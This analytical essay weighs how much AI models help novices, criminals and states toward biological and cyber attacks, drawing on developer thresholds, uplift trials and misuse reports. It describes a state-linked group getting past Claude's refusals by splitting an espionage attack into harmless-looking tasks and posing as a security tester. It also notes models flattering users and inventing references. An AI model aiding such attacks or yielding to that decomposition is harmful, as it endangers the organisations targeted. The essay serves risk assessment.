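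That omission follows from the assumption that experts can already make known weapons, but it seems that many cannot. The experts in the study by Rose and colleagues thought that even highly skilled individuals would often fail with a known pandemic virus, so a model could still help them a good deal. A model that can coach a novice through the work will usually help an expert too, so the novice threshold may catch it, but that threshold would miss a model whose advice only an expert could follow.

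### Why the user fades from view outside biology

All these thresholds for biological weapons specify the user's level of ability. The thresholds for computer attacks hardly mention it, and in those for automated AI research, the person helped is normally the company's own employee.

Thresholds for biology and cybersecurity differ in large part because of who does the work. In biology, the model has so far mostly advised a person at a bench, and the result depends on that person's manual skill and judgement. In hacking, the model can take the actions itself. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity therefore describes the task: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. One way a model can reach the Critical threshold is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target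 when a person gives it only a high-level goal. These thresholds measure difficulty by the target's defences instead of the attacker's training.

OpenAI's High level also addresses the scale of attacks. Thousands of competent criminals already break into networks, and OpenAI says it worries that automation would remove the limits on how many attacks they can carry out. A skilled gang could gain more from this than a beginner. The corresponding tier in OpenAI's legal framework does specify a user, requiring substantial uplift to "small organizations", but this refers to size, not ability. Google DeepMind's level for cyber attacks specifies no actor, and Meta describes outcomes such as the automated break-in of a well-protected corporate network. Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for cyber attacks.

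For AI research, OpenAI instead uses its own researchers' work in 2024 as the baseline. A model reaches the High level if it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. One sign of that would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

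A model crosses Anthropic's corresponding threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple every year, a ninefold gain, so the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. OpenAI's speed test is much more demanding on paper, requiring a fivefold speedup rather than a twofold one, although the companies measure progress differently.

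These descriptions name no attacker because the threshold concerns every actor. The danger is that faster research would bring every other dangerous ability sooner and could upset the balance of power between countries. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that all developers show that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For automated research, it recommends that they show this for every user, including teams backed by the most powerful states, and for their own employees up to the chief executive.

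For the High level in AI research, OpenAI requires only security controls, without the misuse safeguards it requires in biology. That makes sense if the main fear is that someone will steal the model and use it to speed up their own research, because a chatbot filter that blocks questions about pathogens wouldn't prevent that.

### What the words leave undecided

Neither "significantly help" nor OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" has an agreed measure. In the previous section's invented table, a model raised a novice's chance of success with a known weapon from 0.1 to 1 per cent. That is a tenfold increase, but also a rise of less than one percentage point. Two honest people could read the same trial and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the policies give no way to decide who is right. A figure like Righetti's 10 extra graduates in 100 could settle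 it, but neither company has written one into its threshold.

Even with an agreed figure, it would be hard to observe whether a model had reached it. Companies test substitutes for the dangerous task, and OpenAI says that a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI then weighs expert opinion and other evidence and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it has sometimes applied safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, so safeguards may begin some way below the written threshold.

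Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is especially hard to test. Nobody can recruit a sample of the leading specialists for an uplift study or have them work on a pandemic weapon. The threshold also requires the team to get from design to release. A model that replaced the specialist in designing the agent but left the team unable to work out how to spread it would apparently not qualify, though it might have removed the hardest part.

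Anthropic has had as much trouble with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out that new models had reached its earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The version 3.0 wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, and doubling researchers' output need not double progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant faster progress.

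By July a further case had come up, in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress are declining, so the overall pace stays the same. The uplift from AI is enormous, but in version 3.4 Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold, because the two trends might continue to cancel out and the company wants to detect self-reinforcing progress. It conceded in the same note that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Excluding this case is sensible for that purpose, but it shows that uplift is not always the quantity a company cares about.

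When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged more generally that preset capability levels were more ambiguous than it expected. It had already dropped tests specified in advance in October 2024, along with a rule that models stay a set distance below each threshold, because the science was not mature enough to determine that distance. Since then it has asked for an argument that a model is safe. Fixed tests can miss a new danger or trigger safeguards too early, and they become outdated quickly. OpenAI has moved the same way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new safety cases and a review before a model advances from one stage to the next.

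An argument can be adapted to the facts better than a test can, but it is also easier to win when the company making it is the judge. Anthropic warns that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide. Its policy requires outside review only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits too much for readers to judge it, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

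The consequences of reaching a threshold have loosened along with the tests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not unconditionally promise to meet the second, stricter list. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to careless ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers the exact text less important than usual because the policy is built around flexibility. In a companion essay, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but credits it for admitting the change in advance.

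The exact wording of a threshold still determines whose misuse a company looks for. A developer whose threshold describes a science graduate will recruit science graduates for its trials, but it needs other evidence if the threshold describes a team that lacks a specialist.

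## What trials and misuse cases show about help to less skilled actors

Uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with people who do not, were still rare for biological weapons in mid-2025. In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and credited only Anthropic with a trial.

### Two days to write a plan

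Anthropic ran the trial before it released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and described it in the models' system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Groups of 8 to 10 outside participants had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

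The control group scored 25 per cent on average, the Sonnet 4 users 42 per cent and the Opus 4 users 63 per cent. Anthropic expresses uplift as a ratio to the control group's score, which gives 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 would add significant risk. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, but that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to rule out needing them.

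The ratio is uncertain because the groups were so small. Anthropic gives margins of 11 to 13 points on each average. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the ratio for the same Opus 4 plans would have been nearly 2.9, which is above the threshold. A ratio of 5 was impossible, because a perfect score is only four times 25 per cent.

All the participants made critical errors, with or without a model. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic adds that those with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer. But a plan that gets nine of its ten steps right might score 90 per cent and still fail to produce a weapon, because the tenth step is essential. If every plan contained at least one fatal mistake, the rise in scores from 25 to 63 per cent might have barely changed the chance of success.

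However, the participants handed in their plans after two days and never had to carry them out. Someone who tried to carry out a plan would discover some of the mistakes and could ask the model about each one. The score doesn't measure how often that would make a failing plan work. It also doesn't measure access to materials, manual skill or patience, which is why Anthropic calls such trials substantially weaker proxies for real attacks.

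The trial does show that people with a 2025 model could put together much better information in two days than people with a search engine. This advantage seems to have been new. Anthropic notes that a similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model.

The trial used models without safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same help. The scores are closer to what someone could achieve with stolen weights, or with a jailbreak that left the model's abilities intact. In Anthropic's limited testing, many jailbreaks made the answers worse, often much worse.

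### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic had also run a laboratory test in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. It saw no sign of uplift, but the people who had only the internet did surprisingly well. This suggested that tacit knowledge might be a lower barrier than many experts thought, though eight people were too few to be conclusive. Anthropic then helped sponsor a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

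Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti as a senior author, report the trial's results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half of them from biological subjects. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

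The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added when OpenAI released it in August. The models ran without safety filters. All participants had a four-hour lesson in using language models before they were assigned to a group.

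The five tasks were a proxy for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measure RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

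Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main measure, which was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
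| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference amounted to one person. The interval is wide enough to include both a three-quarters reduction in the success rate and an increase to two and a half times the rate without models.

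The trial was too small because the work was much harder than anyone had predicted. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish, while experts and superforecasters had expected 12 and 27 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a model that doubled the odds of success.

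In the scenario Righetti uses for his risk estimates, a model enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus. At the top of the trial's interval, the success rate would rise from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, or nearly 11 extra people in every 100. So the trial shows no sign that mid-2025 models could provide that much help, but it can't quite rule it out. The comparison is rough, because Righetti's scenario involves a virus as complex as influenza and allows three months.

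The other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Pooling the five tasks gave an estimated ratio of 1.42, with an 85.5 per cent probability that the true effect was positive, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. Participants with models grew their cells about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with models than without. These results overlap, since anyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones.

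Some results suggest why the models did not help more. They gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. A novice is unlikely to notice such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

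Participants who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the laboratory was already equipped, the materials were on hand, the DNA task was simplified, and nobody had to combine the pieces into one project. It was harder in others, because participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and the 39 sessions added up to only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A determined attacker could work for longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because models and people's skill in using them are improving.

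Commentators can read this kind of evidence very differently. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, give examples of models' guidance and conclude that models can already lead motivated users towards a biological weapon. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that the 1.42 uplift Anthropic cites would not worry him much. He is more concerned about a tenfold gain, or about people becoming able to do something they could not do at all before.

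These positions conflict less than they seem to. Brent and McKelvey's claim concerns what a model can explain, while the trial measured what beginners could do with the explanation in two months. A ratio averaged over all participants could also hide the change that thezvi fears. If a model enabled two people in 100 to succeed who otherwise had no chance, and made no difference to the other 98, a trial of this size would probably not detect the effect.

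### Why Anthropic treats its novice threshold as crossed

Despite these modest laboratory results, Anthropic now treats its strongest models as if they had crossed the threshold for helping novices with known weapons, partly because the evidence from novices is old. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 but repeated the planning result from Opus 4, because it had not rerun the trial. It reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the result might show that a model can do without ASL-3 safeguards. Since Opus 4, it has applied those safeguards to any model with similar or greater general ability, regardless of trial results.

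This makes sense as a way to spend a testing budget. If Anthropic wrongly assumes that a model is dangerous, it pays for unnecessary filters and inconveniences some biologists, whereas the opposite mistake could contribute to a catastrophe. But it also means that Anthropic is least likely to run trials with novices on the models most likely to help them.

Automated tests provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic had set 0.8 as the score at which a model would need ASL-3 safeguards on two long tasks in planning virology work. By February its models' best scores were 0.89 and 0.91. On a test of practical virology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent, against 22 per cent for human experts. These results make it hard to argue that the models lack the knowledge, but the tests are less useful for measuring further progress. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure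 the risk* points out that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind. The laboratory trial also showed that much can go wrong when a novice tries to put a model's knowledge into practice.

Newer trials with people don't fill the gap either. Anthropic ran a trial on writing virology procedures with Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from 2026. *Section 2*, hugobowne's online summary of the model's system card, reports that the average score rose from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for users of Opus 4.6.

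The gain is about two and a half times, almost exactly the ratio for Opus 4 in 2025. The match means little because the task was different and the participants had doctorates in biology, as hugobowne notes in *CB Threat Models*. The same summary gives the verdict on Mythos Preview as "threshold likely crossed", because the model offers specific, usable information that saves even experts a lot of time. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since a model that saves experts time won't necessarily bring success to a beginner, who may not know which question to ask.

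By the August 2026 Risk Report, the harder question for Anthropic was whether its models could help with novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged its models may significantly help the relevant actors, but held that the models could not yet replace scarce experts. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for the later Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the evidence for that conclusion because it rests on perhaps fewer than ten experts.

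thezvi thinks the evidence on Mythos 5, the strongest model available to outsiders in August, pointed to a good deal of uplift. He complains that Anthropic partly explained this away by stressing the model's poor strategic judgement, while also imposing very strict filters on biology. The two responses are compatible, since a developer can doubt that a model is dangerous and still decline to bet on it. Once a model has the safeguards that go with a threshold, the company also has little reason to prove that the model has crossed it.

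### 133 million exchanges without filters

However, from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 filters, until April 2026, the filters that block biological weapons content did not run on traffic from contractors. These contractors work for outside vendors that Anthropic pays. They talk to its models and rate the answers, and Anthropic uses the ratings in training. About 50,000 people had access, The Next Web reports, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

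The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nobody received a warning. The vendors had checked the contractors, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the poorly resourced attackers described in its threshold for known weapons.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

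This is reassuring about what happened, but Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor during this period, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. An attacker in that role would have looked like any other red-teamer. Red-teaming had produced about 380 of the marked transcripts, so a sample of 30 would easily miss one person.

The review provides very little evidence about how much a model helps. Righetti's central estimates of intent imply about a 1 in 700 chance that a group of 50,000 science graduates includes anyone who makes a serious attempt in a given year, or about 1 in 70 if they are all specialists. Anthropic should therefore have expected to find nobody, however much the model helped, unless an attacker had learned of the gap and applied for a job.

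Anthropic also argues that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, because the conversations were mostly short and it expects a novice to need weeks of guidance. thezvi disputes this, arguing that an attacker may be stuck at only one point and that a single good answer could be enough. The laboratory trial gives some support to each side. Its participants asked an average of 23 questions a day and most still failed, which suggests that short conversations would rarely be enough for a beginner to succeed. But someone who has already done most of the work, and is therefore unlikely to be a novice, may need only one correction.

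After the discovery, Anthropic raised its February rating of the risk posed by known weapons from "very low" to "low". It also said that finding one such gap made it more likely that others existed. This second point seems more important, because Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk when it published the February report.

### Computer crime, where misuse is visible

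Biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to rely on substitutes for real cases. Computer crime is common and has victims who notice it. Much of the work also passes through the model, so a developer can read what a criminal asked for and often see what the model did.

Anthropic's 2025 system card described two informal levels of concern for cyber attacks. At the lower level, a model substantially helps unskilled actors or lets elite hackers run many more operations. At the higher level, a model lets a state with few resources operate like the best state hacking groups. The cases since then mostly concern the lower level.

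Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes one of the clearest cases of AI helping a less skilled actor. A criminal with only basic coding skills used Claude to make ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The criminal sold it to others, who did not need the skill to write it either.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Anthropic does not measure these in a common unit, but its account of criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, illustrates all three.

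One intruder went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A French-speaking operator collected 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another attacker broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That attacker also copied login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

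Some of the same people were careless. The French-speaking operator exposed the address of one of his servers and left passwords where investigators could find them. He had apparently used the model to produce as much as a larger team would, but without such a team's discipline.

Anthropic concludes from cases like these that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It says a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. It adds that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

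The wording does not mean that individuals can now do everything states can. Labour and tools are only two of a state's advantages, and a lone criminal still lacks the others, such as protection from arrest. States also use the same models, as Anthropic's case of a suspected Russian espionage group shows, so they may increase their lead in other ways.

It is also unclear whether the individuals were unskilled. Anthropic claims in the heading of its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, but its section on ShinyHunters refers to "several advanced threat actors". The group's members already knew which data was valuable and how to extort money for it. The cases are good evidence that one competent criminal can now do the work of several, but weaker evidence that a beginner can become a competent criminal. The ransomware seller of 2025 is a better example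 of that. The NCSC forecast in 2024 that AI would not help novices move through a network. That forecast may now be out of date, but these cases don't prove it.

Misuse cases also lack a control group, because nobody can watch the same criminal attack the same company without a model. Investigators have to judge what the work would have required without one. They can do this fairly safely for an operation in which agents did almost everything in 34 hours, but it is much harder when a criminal used a model to tidy up code that he could have copied from a forum.

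### The cases nobody sees

Anthropic says that it chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel, and that they are not typical. They also include only misuse of Claude that Anthropic detected, which leaves out criminals careful enough to avoid detection and those who used another company's model or ran an open-weight one on their own machines. Choosing the most striking cases makes the average misuser look more capable than he is, and the missing cases make misuse look rarer than it is. We can't use a list of disrupted operations to work out what share of misusers gained anything, because those who tried and gave up seldom appear in it.

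The misuse cases also lag behind the most capable models, though less than the trials do. All the malicious hacking that Anthropic reports used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found none on the stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against such use. The laboratory trial began with the older Opus 4, and thezvi estimates that the later step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview alone was as large as several ordinary releases.

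The September report also includes biological cases. WDBO (2026), a US broadcaster, reports that unnamed people tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Such requests show that the interest exists, but they are poor evidence of uplift, which would depend on Claude's answer and on what the person could do with it in a laboratory.

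Even a user's intention can be hard to judge from one message, since vaccine researchers ask some of the same questions as someone planning an attack. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that a hacking campaign or work on a biological weapon can consist entirely of requests that look harmless on their own, but reading a month of requests together may reveal it.

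## What states can already do, and what AI could add

Most of the people in these trials and criminal cases had little money or little training. Leading states have plenty of both, and AI companies worry less that their models will help them with known weapons. These states have laboratories, professional hackers and scientists who have worked with dangerous pathogens for years, so they learn little from a model that explains established methods. If they want a model, they can train or buy one. On this view, leading states refrain from using their worst weapons because they fear retaliation and are bound by treaties, and access to a chatbot doesn't remove either constraint.

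The US government is one state that can easily buy access to AI, and the filters that might stop a novice are no technical obstacle to it. In February 2026 Anthropic was offering a version of Claude on the government's Secret and Top Secret networks, where it did not require the filters that block biological weapons content elsewhere. It was willing to serve any authorised user, and millions of people hold the necessary clearances. Presumably many of them have good reasons to ask about pathogens, such as planning defences.

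### State biological programmes

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme. It continued the programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, in 1975. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, many of them for Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The programme's scientists had turned several diseases into weapons using the biology of the 1970s and 1980s, without AI.

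The US State Department (2025) reviews each year whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. Its report on 2024 raises concerns about four countries' biological work.

| Country | US finding | Reported capability |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Can produce biological weapons and use them for a range of military purposes |
| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins, and can alter organisms genetically |
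| Iran | Has not given up its intention to research agents for offensive use | Could turn civilian and defensive research to making lethal agents if its leaders asked |
| China | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s; its recent military research on toxins raises concern | Reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague and several other agents in the past |

The department thinks Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. A military institute near Moscow that once worked on turning viruses into weapons was still undergoing multimillion-dollar renovations in 2024.

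These findings come from a rival government that keeps much of its evidence secret, and such judgements can be badly wrong. In 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but inspectors found none after the invasion. The findings also vary in strength, since the department accuses only Russia and North Korea of currently having an offensive programme. But the argument about states depends only on capability, which is easier to establish than intention. Few people would doubt that Russia's military virologists could make a known weapon without a chatbot's help.

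The argument's claim about restraint is harder to judge. All four of these countries were among the treaty's 186 members at the end of 2024, so membership evidently does not guarantee that a state has no programme. But the US thinks Russia and North Korea could each make a biological weapon, and neither is known to have used one for mass killing, so something other than a lack of knowledge must be holding them back.

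Fear of retaliation is one explanation. Another is that biological weapons are not very useful to an army, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. When the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, it already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies and saw little military need for biological ones as well.

How much AI could add depends on why states hold back. If they fear retaliation, a better weapon would not tempt them much unless it also hid who had used it. But if the weapons are too hard to control, a model that helped design a more controllable one would remove the reason for restraint. In the formula for added harm, that would raise the chance of use as well as the chance of success.

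### What is known about cyber agencies

States hide their hacking abilities, so most public knowledge of them comes from operations that went wrong and tools that leaked. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged machines for enriching uranium at an Iranian plant. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Building it required detailed knowledge of the plant's industrial equipment as well as of computers.

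In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying for the US and protects secret government networks. One tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had known about for years. Within months, hackers whom Western governments linked to North Korea and Russia had used the tool in attacks that spread around the world.

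That episode supports the view that the best agencies can do things outsiders cannot. It also shows a weakness in treating states as a single class, because a capability that one state has had for years can still be new to another. Two other governments with serious hacking programmes apparently found the NSA's tool worth adopting.

### States that lack a specialist

Anthropic's February report makes the same distinction for biology. In discussing its concern about novel weapons, it focuses on programmes with moderate resources and cites the State Department's findings as evidence that secret programmes exist. Those findings show that some states can already make biological weapons, which lowers the uplift from a model, but also that some governments want them, which gives a capable model potential misusers.

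Governments have long acted as if a shortage of specialists holds back weapons programs in weaker states. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, largely because they feared that poorer states would hire them. If a model could do such a scientist's work, governments would find it much harder to keep from buyers than a few thousand people whose addresses they knew.

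An invented example shows why a moderately capable state might gain so much from AI. Suppose building a weapon takes ten steps, and the whole effort fails if any step fails. The leading state is good at all ten. The moderately capable state is equally good at nine, but nobody there has ever done the tenth. The novice is bad at all of them.

| Invented actor | Chance of success at each step, without AI | With AI | Chance that all ten steps work |
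|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 95% | 96% | 60% → 66% |
| Moderate state | 95% for nine steps, 30% for one | 95% for nine, 70% for one | 19% → 44% |
| Novice | 30% | 50% | 0.0006% → 0.1% |

The moderate state's chance of success rises by 25 percentage points because the model fixes its one weak step. The leading state gains about 7 points. The novice improves greatly at every step but still almost always fails. If real projects are like this, AI gives the most uplift per actor to those who already have nearly everything they need. Novices are dangerous mainly because there are more of them and those who try intend to attack.

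The example assumes that advice can fix the weak step, but a model can't supply missing equipment. The State Department thinks even China probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, and North Korea is still trying to obtain biological equipment and materials abroad. The department also thinks China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons, though it doesn't estimate how much they would help or claim that China has used them for this. This suggests that even experienced states could gain something from AI.

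### Expert trials and novel weapons

A state's experience helps it less with a weapon that nobody has made than with one that already exists. In February, Anthropic summarised several trials and tests of how far Claude Opus 4.6 could help experts develop new weapons.

In one trial, designed by Deloitte, people with doctoral-level expertise wrote step-by-step procedures for reconstructing a difficult virus. The procedures contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to ruin the work. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the higher level of danger it was testing for, so Opus 4.6 was well on the safe side of the threshold.

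The danger could grow faster than the average number of critical failures suggests. If mistakes were scattered at random, an average of 5.6 would leave about one procedure in 270 with no critical failure, while an average of 1.8 would leave one in six. In the later trial with Claude Mythos Preview, described in the previous section, the average fell by about a third, from 6.6 for users of Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for users of the new model. On the same assumption, the share of procedures with no critical failure would rise tenfold, from about one in 735 to one in 74. Real mistakes are not random, since some experts are better than others and nearly everyone gets certain steps wrong, so these figures only show how an average can mislead.

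Opus 4.6 had 5.6 failures in one trial and 6.6 in another, presumably because the participants, the task or the grading differed, so small changes between trials mean little. Anthropic counts the virus reconstruction trial as evidence about novel weapons, but reconstructing a virus is different from inventing one. The trial is probably better evidence about whether a model could help a competent team with a known weapon that is very hard to make.

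Two other exercises came closer to invention. In one, experts with doctorates wrote detailed reports on new biological procedures with the model's help, and other experts judged how worrying the results were. Some reports worried some judges, but none worried all of them. In the other, specialists in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days trying to get Opus 4.6 to help with ideas and designs for biological weapons. They found it useful for quickly summarising papers and producing many ideas, but it seldom offered an insight beyond the published literature. It also flattered its users, made up references and was bad at telling a promising idea from an implausible one.

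These faults would hinder a novice more than a good laboratory. A state's specialists can recognise an invented reference and pick out one good idea among ten, while a novice might spend months on a bad one. So the finding that Opus 4.6 mainly added speed and breadth is only partly reassuring. Speed matters less to a state that is content with a weapon it already has, but a programme searching for something new could test more ideas each year with the same staff.

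The automated test results were less reassuring than the experts' assessments. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, which Anthropic uses as a rough stand-in for designing novel weapons, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. It also passed the upper threshold on three of six computing tasks that involved analysing or altering pathogens. Anthropic describes the creative test as weak evidence because nobody knows what score would correspond to real danger. The red-teamers doubted the model's originality, which suggests that answering set questions well is easier than choosing the right question.

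Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not give substantial help with novel weapons, and rated the risk as low but very uncertain. By August it was less sure about its newer models. The direction of these results is clear, even though the trials are small and differ from one another.

Filters are also poorly suited to this danger. In February, Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to every use that might contribute to a novel weapon, because many of those uses are ordinary biology and blocking them could slow useful research. It was unsure whether any set of measures could make the risk very low without unacceptable drawbacks. A state programme with a civilian front would be especially hard to filter out, because a vaccine laboratory could ask most of the same questions.

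### Espionage by the thousand

Even a state with excellent hackers has a limited number of them. A model that only matches their skill may still let the state attack far more targets.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that in September it had disrupted an espionage campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. To get past Claude's refusals, the group divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless and claimed to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

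Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If operators' time were the only limit, cutting their share of the work to 10–20 per cent would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. But other limits would remain, such as choosing targets and making sense of the stolen material.

Outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was as new as Anthropic suggested. Hackers had for years used scripts to automate parts of their work, and the group had relied mostly on freely available tools. Anthropic also published none of the technical traces that would have let other defenders check its account. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check the results.

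The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is also ambiguous. If it counts actions, it may exaggerate the model's contribution, because one human decision about which network to enter can matter more than a thousand automated probes. The people who built the system around Claude had already put considerable skill into it. Success against a few of 30 targets is weak evidence that the model was better than a good human team.

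But the campaign still counts somewhat against the view that states gain little. China has experienced hackers and its own AI companies, yet a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese government chose Claude, an American hosted model whose developer could watch what the group was doing. Perhaps the group wanted to experiment, or didn't expect anyone to notice. The simplest explanation is that Claude saved it enough work to be worth the risk of being seen. Even a state that can train or buy its own models may not have ones as good as the best on sale.

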